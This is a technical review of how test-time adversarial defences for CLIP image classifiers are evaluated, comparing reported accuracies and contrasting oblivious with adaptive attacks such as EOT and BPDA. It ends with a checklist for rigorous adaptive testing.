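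At 1/255, the original results on the same 12 datasets average 40.57%, eight points above the 32.35% that Malik and colleagues report. The scoring can't explain the whole gap. On Food101, TTC's accuracy is 57.84% in the original results but 35.27% in theirs, a difference of 22.6 points. CLIP misclassifies only 16.1% of the clean Food101 images, so excluding every gain on those images would lower the score by at most 16.1 points. Something else must account for the remaining 6.5 points or more. The attacks appear to match, so the likely cause is the use of five counterattack steps against an attack that needs only two.

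The gap between the original average of 20.63% and Kim and Um's 6.8% is harder to explain. On the nine datasets that both papers use, the averages are 16.7% and 6.8%, so the choice of datasets accounts for about four of the 14 points. The other ten could come from the longer attack, the smaller number of counterattack steps or the different test images.

The longer attack probably did not cause the lower accuracy, because TTC's accuracy rose under it in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Using only two counterattack steps is a more likely cause, since Xing and colleagues found that attacks at 4/255 needed more. But they plot that result without exact figures, and the longer attack might affect a two-step counterattack differently. Running TTC with two and five steps against both PGD-10 and PGD-100, on the same test images, would separate the effects of attack length and counterattack length.

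We can't separate the causes of the 2.7% figure on ImageNet, because Nie and colleagues changed the CLIP version, the number of attack steps and the loss from the original, and perhaps the defence's settings too. In their other results, TTC averages 24.5% on ViT-B/16 and 30.9% on ViT-B/32 at 1/255, which suggests how much the CLIP version might matter.

### Did anyone retune the baselines?

Researchers who propose a new defence usually run the older ones themselves, and they have more reason to look for good settings for their own method. In the three later papers, Kim and Um used "default hyperparameters" for their baselines, Nie and colleagues used "original hyperparameter settings", and Malik and colleagues used each method's recommended configuration. Despite the similar wording, the papers apparently ran TTC in at least two different configurations.

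Keeping the original settings is easy to defend, because it prevents the new paper from quietly weakening a competitor. But it can put an older defence at a disadvantage when the attack or model changes. Kim and Um provide some evidence of this. They varied the size of TTC's counterattack on four versions of CLIP, with PGD attacks at 4/255, and averaged over ten datasets:

| CLIP version | TTC, counterattack of 4/255 | TTC, 8/255 | TTC, 16/255 | MAC, 16/255 |
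|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 23.9% | 38.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.8% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 46.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 25.8% | 64.3% |

On ViT-L/14, raising the counterattack budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased TTC's robust accuracy by 21 points and lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. TTC can therefore do much better on that model against this attack than its default setting suggests. MAC still outperforms TTC by a wide margin on every version, so retuning TTC's budget would not have changed the ranking. The sweep didn't include the number of counterattack steps, which Xing and colleagues considered the most important setting. For MAC, Kim and Um varied the number of steps, the number of views and the threshold on the ten test datasets, and the threshold they adopted gave the highest robust accuracy.

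TTC's results also depend on the threshold of its gate. In Xing and colleagues' experiments at 1/255, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25 increased average robust accuracy from 39.17% to 42.62% and lowered clean accuracy from 59.75% to 57.31%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 28.75% to 44.20%. If a later defence beats TTC by three points at the default threshold, the gain might only reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

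Xing and colleagues faced the same problem in the original paper, because there was no earlier test-time defence for CLIP to compare with. They adapted two defences from other classifiers, Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense, and kept the original numbers of steps, 2 and 20. But they tuned a third baseline, the transformation ensemble TTE, to CLIP by choosing the nine views that worked best.

To compare defences fairly, the experimenter tunes them on datasets set aside for tuning, tries the same number of configurations for each defence, and picks the configuration with the highest robust accuracy among those that keep the loss of clean accuracy within a shared limit. Reporting results for both the original and retuned settings shows how much the tuning contributed.

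A paper can also copy published figures instead of rerunning the baseline. Kim and Um do this in a supplementary comparison on five datasets, where TTC averages 23.93% and MAC 36.83% under PGD-10 at 4/255. Copying keeps the settings the original designers chose, but the old and new defences are then tested on different attacked images. It also means that TTC appears with five counterattack steps in one of Kim and Um's tables and apparently two in the others.

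### What to share

All four papers have public code, which lets readers rerun the experiments but doesn't show which command produced which table. Kim and Um had access to TTC's code, but their configuration still differed from that of the original test at 4/255. A paper should therefore include the exact command or configuration file for every row of its results, including the baselines. This should specify the CLIP weights, list of test images, prompts, preprocessing, all attack and defence settings, library versions and random seeds.

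Sharing the attacked images would remove most of the remaining uncertainty. Every later paper that uses the same undefended model can reuse one set. At 224 × 224 pixels and one byte per colour value, the 142,606 images in Malik and colleagues' main test would take up about 21 gigabytes uncompressed for each attack and budget. Whoever publishes the images should measure undefended CLIP on the stored files, because rounding to whole colour values can weaken an attack at 1/255.

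If two papers test TTC on the same attacked images but report different figures, researchers can compare the predictions image by image. If the predictions match without the defence but differ with it, the difference comes from the defence's settings, code or random noise. Designers could eventually tune new defences to a public set of attacked images, so a paper should also report results on newly generated ones.

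## Checking the result against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can attack the defended model directly, as the attacker who darkened both pixels did in the two-pixel example. Researchers have re-tested many defences this way, and robust accuracy has usually fallen sharply, sometimes to zero.

### Why oblivious accuracy is an upper limit

As Carlini and Wagner noted for detectors, an informed attacker can always use the oblivious attack and then try something else wherever it fails. The strongest informed attack therefore succeeds at least as often as any oblivious attack with the same budget.

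To write this down, let $x_i^{\text{obl}}$ be the oblivious attacker's version of image $i$, and let $R(\epsilon)$ again be the defended model's accuracy against the best possible attack. Then

$$R(\epsilon)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x_i^{\text{obl}})=y_i\big]$$

where the right-hand side is the oblivious accuracy. For a random defence, the probability of a correct answer replaces each indicator.

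The accuracy that remains under an adaptive attack is also an upper limit on the defence's true robustness, so the lower of the oblivious and adaptive figures is closer to the truth. If an oblivious attack leaves 45% accuracy and an adaptive attack leaves 60%, the adaptive attack is too weak, because it missed adversarial images that the oblivious attack had already found. If the adaptive attack leaves 20%, it has improved on the oblivious one, but a better attack might still reach zero.

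*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a case in which this comparison exposed a weak test. Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they attacked the defended model with perturbations of about 8/255. Adversarial images made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, so the attack with full access to the defended model had done worse than one with no access. Athalye and colleagues then built a better adaptive attack, which lowered accuracy to 30%.

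### How an adaptive attack works

If a defence is deterministic and differentiable, the attacker can run PGD on the defended model $\hat h$ instead of $h$. Test-time defences often add random choices, steps without a useful gradient, or a gate, and the attacker has to handle each of these differently.

With a random defence, the gradient from a single run may reflect one particular crop or noise pattern. The attacker therefore averages over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). For a random transformation $t$,

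$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[L(h(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(h(t_j(x)),y\big)$$

The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random choices, but not which choices it will make on a given run. The number of samples, $k$, varies widely between attacks. Athalye and colleagues found 10 enough for a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, while a later attack on a purification defence used 200.

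Some steps have no useful gradient. Reducing the colour depth to 3 bits, for example, rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels. A tiny change in the input normally leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence $g$ to compute the prediction, but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest replacement is the identity:

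$$\nabla_x L\big(h(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_z L\big(h(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attack then keeps changing each pixel in a useful direction until its value crosses a rounding threshold. Lowering a value from 0.51 to 0.49, a change of about 5/255, moves the rounded value from 4/7 to 3/7, a change of about 36/255. The defence therefore makes the attacker's change about seven times larger for a pixel near a threshold.

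A counterattack such as TTC runs its own optimisation on each image. Computing the gradient through all its steps can be slow, and the gradient may vanish or explode. The attacker can instead treat the counterattack's perturbation as a constant when computing the gradient, then recalculate it at the next step of the attack.

A gate gives the attacker two routes. Suppose that the defence applies its correction $D$ when a suspicion score $s(x')$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, and otherwise uses the undefended model. The attacker can keep the gate closed and fool the undefended model by maximising

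$$L\big(h(x'),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;s(x')-\gamma\big)$$

or hold it open and make the correction itself go wrong by maximising

$$L\big(D(x'),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\gamma-s(x')\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the gate receives. The image is broken if either route works, so a test that tries only one of them can overstate the defence's robustness.

### Input transformations and denoisers

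Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unhelpful to an attacker. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Guo and colleagues' five input transformations were among the six. In the original tests, the best of them kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet against the weakest attack tested, which had a normalised $L_2$-dissimilarity of 0.01. For typical images, that is a root-mean-square change of only about 1.3/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced those results on another network, then attacked 1,000 random images, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They used EOT for cropping, BPDA for colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both for total variance minimisation and quilting. At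 the same dissimilarity, accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and the network assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class. Athalye and colleagues add that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

EOT also defeated the random resizing and padding defence from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Its designers' strongest attack averaged over a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, and the defended model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images that were classified correctly before the attack. They dismissed a larger version of this attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead sampled new patterns throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0% with perturbations of about 8/255, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the defended model was wrong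 in all ten trials.

The next re-test, Athalye and Carlini's *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined two defences for ImageNet classifiers. Pixel Deflection randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) cleans the image with a trained neural network. HGD's designers had acknowledged that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious by Carlini and Wagner's definition.

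Pixel Deflection and HGD both fell to 0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, smaller than the budgets in the original papers. Athalye and Carlini needed BPDA to break Pixel Deflection. For HGD, they only had to run ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, because the denoiser is differentiable and not random. The oblivious test of HGD had therefore missed a weakness that the most basic adaptive attack could reveal.

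### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. These defences are more elaborate and run an iterative computation on each input. They include Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense, two older defences that Xing and colleagues adapted to CLIP as baselines for TTC. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The last column gives the slowdown compared with the undefended model.

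| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Undefended model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step learned purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
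| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from Croce, Gowal and colleagues' reproduction of the original oblivious test, for which the designers had reported 50%.

Four defences left the model less robust than it was without them, although the one-point loss for contrastive purification is too small to mean much. Anti-adversary made no difference. The other four improved on very weak models, but none came close to the 63.0% that Hedge Defense's adversarially trained model achieved without the defence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues conclude that none of the nine significantly improves on a good model without test-time optimisation.

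An oblivious test would have suggested the opposite for several of these defences:

| Defence and dataset | Undefended model | Defended, oblivious attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense, CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| Contrastive purification, CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% |

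In every row, the defence appears to add robustness under the oblivious attack but loses some under the adaptive one. AID-purifier's original evaluation included an adaptive attack, but it did no better than the non-adaptive version, a sign that it was too weak.

The 79.2% accuracy reported for Anti-adversary breaks the upper-limit rule. The defence pushes the image towards whatever class the model already predicts, which makes the model more confident without changing its decision. The gradient becomes tiny, so attacks on the defended model stall. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked the undefended model with APGD and passed the resulting images through the defence. This oblivious attack was the stricter test, leaving 63.7% accuracy, more than 15 points below the reported figure.

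A better oblivious attack was enough for SODEF too. SODEF scored 60.9% on images that AutoAttack had made on the undefended model. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the undefended model was robust enough that most of these images were unaltered. APGD always perturbs the image, and SODEF scored only 52.2% on APGD images made on the same model.

Score-based purification is closely related to diffusion purification, in which the defender adds random noise to an image and then removes it in small steps with a generative network trained to denoise. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation, and the denoising to restore an ordinary-looking image. The version in the table makes ten noisy copies, cleans each one in ten steps and averages the predictions. These defences are hard to test because they are random, slow and many steps deep. The original designers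 used EOT with BPDA, treating the whole purification as the identity when computing gradients, and measured 69.71% accuracy. Croce, Gowal and colleagues computed the true gradient instead. They ran APGD for only ten steps, averaging 200 gradients at each, and accuracy fell to 33.7%. An approximation that makes an attack work on one defence can weaken an attack on another. Results for newer diffusion defences need the same scrutiny of how the attacker computed the gradient and how many samples went into each average.

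Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack PixelDefend, an earlier generative defence, and reduced its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%. Their attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with the closest one its generative network can produce, succeeded only 45% of the time on handwritten digits. They had found adversarial images that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, but the attack often failed, partly because Defense-GAN's search for the closest image is imprecise.

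### Adaptive tests of CLIP defences

Kim and Um tested their own counterattack, MAC, against an attacker who knows the whole pipeline and computes gradients through it with BPDA. MAC's average accuracy over ten datasets at 4/255 fell from 45.2% under ordinary PGD-100 to 17.5%. They also ran the other defences on the images designed to defeat MAC:

| Defence | PGD-100 on undefended CLIP | Attack designed for MAC |
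|---|---|---|
| MAC | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 2.4% |

Kim and Um point out that MAC still does better than TTC. R-TPT and MTA now do better than MAC, but that doesn't show that they are more robust to informed attackers, because nobody aimed this attack at them. To compare the four, the experimenter would have to design an adaptive attack for each.

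ATAC, which shifts an image's features along the average difference between the original and its altered copies, lost far more. Su and Balogh built two attacks on it, one that opens its gate and one that keeps it closed. "Lure" opens the gate by making the differences line up, and maximises the loss of the corrected prediction. "Avoid" keeps the gate closed while fooling plain CLIP. Both use EOT. For comparison, they ran two adaptive attacks on TTC. One brings the features of the image and its counterattacked version closer together, so that the counterattack achieves little, and the other drives them apart while raising the loss. The table shows averages over six datasets at 4/255.

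| Defence | PGD-10 on undefended CLIP | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 79.67% | 7.71% | 24.58% |
| TTC | 16.46% | 1.11% | 2.43% |

These averages come from the published results for each dataset. Su and Balogh print slightly different ones, including 76.67%, 7.21% and 24.25% for ATAC.

Against an attacker who knows the defence, ATAC's lead over TTC shrinks from 63 points to fewer than seven. All the adaptive accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each dataset contributed only about 240 results, so small differences between datasets mean little.

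Avoid works less well than Lure because its two aims conflict. Pushing the image away from its true class tends to produce the consistent differences that open ATAC's gate. A different objective, such as steering towards one chosen wrong class, might ease this conflict, so the 24.58% figure may reflect this particular attack more than how hard the gate is to evade.

Su and Balogh count it as a further advantage of ATAC that attacking it takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with at most 0.15 for TTC. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, they don't consider one more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

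The largest fall in accuracy was for a defence similar to ATAC. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed directional bias-guided defence (DBD), which makes 31 altered copies of the image, keeps the 16 on which CLIP is most confident, and measures how consistently their features move in one direction. If the consistency score is above 0.8, DBD moves the image's features two and a half times as far in that direction as the average copy. Under PGD-100 at 4/255, DBD scored 99.39% on Caltech101. This is higher than its clean accuracy of 94.8%, so it includes label leakage. An adaptive attack with BPDA and EOT reduced the score to 1.29%. In a milder setting, with ten steps at 1/255 on a ResNet version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 50.79%.

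Undefended CLIP correctly classified 81.05% of the images from the stronger adaptive attack, so most of these images caused errors only after DBD's correction. An oblivious attack would have been very unlikely to find them, because it searches for images that the undefended model misclassifies.

Liu and colleagues observe that about 81% of the attacked images still had a consistency score above the threshold, and argue that the attack remains detectable. But when the score is high, DBD applies its correction instead of rejecting the image, and the correction causes the mistake. Their attack also wasn't designed to lower the score, so the result doesn't show that a detector based on the score would work against an attacker who tried to lower it.

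*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also targets gates. It examines six recent CLIP defences and finds their reported robustness substantially overestimated, because they fail under basic adaptive attacks. All six rely on a gate or a similar measurement, which the paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, manipulates. CLIP-MAD can be combined with existing attacks and doesn't need the gradient through the full defence, which takes a lot of compute to calculate. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of several kinds of defence.

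An attacker who knows how the strong-noise gate in *Beyond False Stability* measures an image can look for images on which it gives the wrong answer. Malik and colleagues consider an oblivious test appropriate because the gate only measures the image and leaves it unchanged, but the detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed did too. The paper also reports results for "EOT-PGD", but its stated protocol makes the attacked images on CLIP alone, so that test isn't adaptive either. Averaging CLIP's gradients adds nothing because plain CLIP is not random.

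### Checking the adaptive attack itself

Running a standard attack on the defended model is not enough, because an attack adapted to the defence may succeed where the standard one fails. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained it very briefly. Every part was differentiable, yet 50-step PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points. A variant of BPDA succeeded against the same models almost every time. They then built three such models on adversarially trained classifiers and combined them into an ensemble that picks one at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

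Attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, can expose this problem in a single model, but the random choice between models defeated them too. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random defence, but Boytsov and colleagues describe the warning as easy to miss. The version of AutoAttack it recommends contains only gradient attacks, which can fail for the same reason.

An adaptive test of a CLIP defence can combine these lessons with the checks that Croce, Gowal and colleagues recommend:

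1. Freeze the defence, including its gate threshold, before designing the attack.
2. Run the defence on the saved oblivious images and record the result for each image.
3. Attack the full defence with APGD and several losses, starting both from random points and from the oblivious images. Use true gradients where possible and BPDA where necessary.
4. For a random defence, increase the number of gradients in each average until accuracy stops falling.
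5. For a gated defence, run one attack that keeps the gate closed and another that holds it open.
6. Run at least one attack that needs no gradients.
7. Report every result, together with the per-image worst case over all of them.

The per-image worst case includes the oblivious images, so accuracy under it can't exceed the oblivious accuracy. Accuracy under the adaptive attack still needs to be reported separately, because the worst-case figure alone could hide a weak adaptive attack. The undefended model's accuracy on the adaptive images is also worth recording, because it shows how many mistakes come from the defence itself, as it did for DBD.

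### Is an unaware attacker realistic?

The usual justification for assuming that an attacker does not know of the defence is the one given for ReACT-CLIP, that CLIP's weights are public but a user's additions may not be. Liu and colleagues argue the same for DBD. Deng and colleagues also make this assumption, and Malik and colleagues call it "a realistic deployment scenario" in *Beyond False Stability*.

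Athalye and Carlini disagree. They write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", and that Carlini and Wagner defined this very weak attacker only to show that some defences fail even against it. In their view, any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. They also say that many older schemes already pass the oblivious test, so passing it is no great achievement. They argue that evaluators should assume even an attacker without access to the system knows the defence exists and lacks only its exact parameters.

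The critics' position follows a long tradition in cryptography of assuming that the enemy knows the whole system except for a secret key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a company that relies on nobody knowing it uses TTC would have to replace the defence itself if the secret got out. The secret is also poorly protected, because TTC, MAC and DBD all have public code, and an attacker who suspects a defence can download the likely candidates and attack each of them. Athalye and colleagues accept that some details may stay secret, but they expect a convincing threat model to assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries. An attacker who can submit images and see the answers may notice that plain CLIP would have answered differently.

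How a wrong guess would affect the attack depends on the defence. Judging by Kim and Um's results, an attacker who prepared for MAC but met R-TPT or TTC would have done slightly better than with ordinary PGD. One who prepared for DBD but met plain CLIP would have failed on most images. An attacker can guard against a wrong guess by optimising against several defences and the undefended model together, though that makes the attack harder.

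In some settings, attackers do not know of the defence. For example, someone might alter images to fool public CLIP and post them online, where many systems later process them. An attacker who wants to fool as many of those systems as possible has little reason to study one company's defence. This argument works only while the defence is rare, because one that most CLIP users adopted would become the obvious target.

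If the attacker is assumed not to know of the defence, an oblivious result directly supports a narrow claim. For example, MAC correctly classified 45.2% of images that an unaware attacker had perturbed with PGD-100 at 4/255. The claim does not cover every unaware attacker, since DI²-FGSM, which also uses no knowledge of MAC, reduced the figure to 21.3%. A general claim needs the worst case over many oblivious attacks and should state that the protection depends on secrecy.

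For someone who rejects the unaware attacker, the same 45.2% is only an upper limit on robustness, and MAC's adaptive result lowers it to 17.5%. On this view, a low oblivious score is still an easy way to rule out a defence, but a high one only justifies running an adaptive attack. Oblivious scores also can't establish which of two defences is more robust. On Caltech101, DBD beat R-TPT by 99.4% to 83.1% in the oblivious test but scored 1.29% against an informed attacker. Comparing the two would require an equally strong attack on R-TPT.
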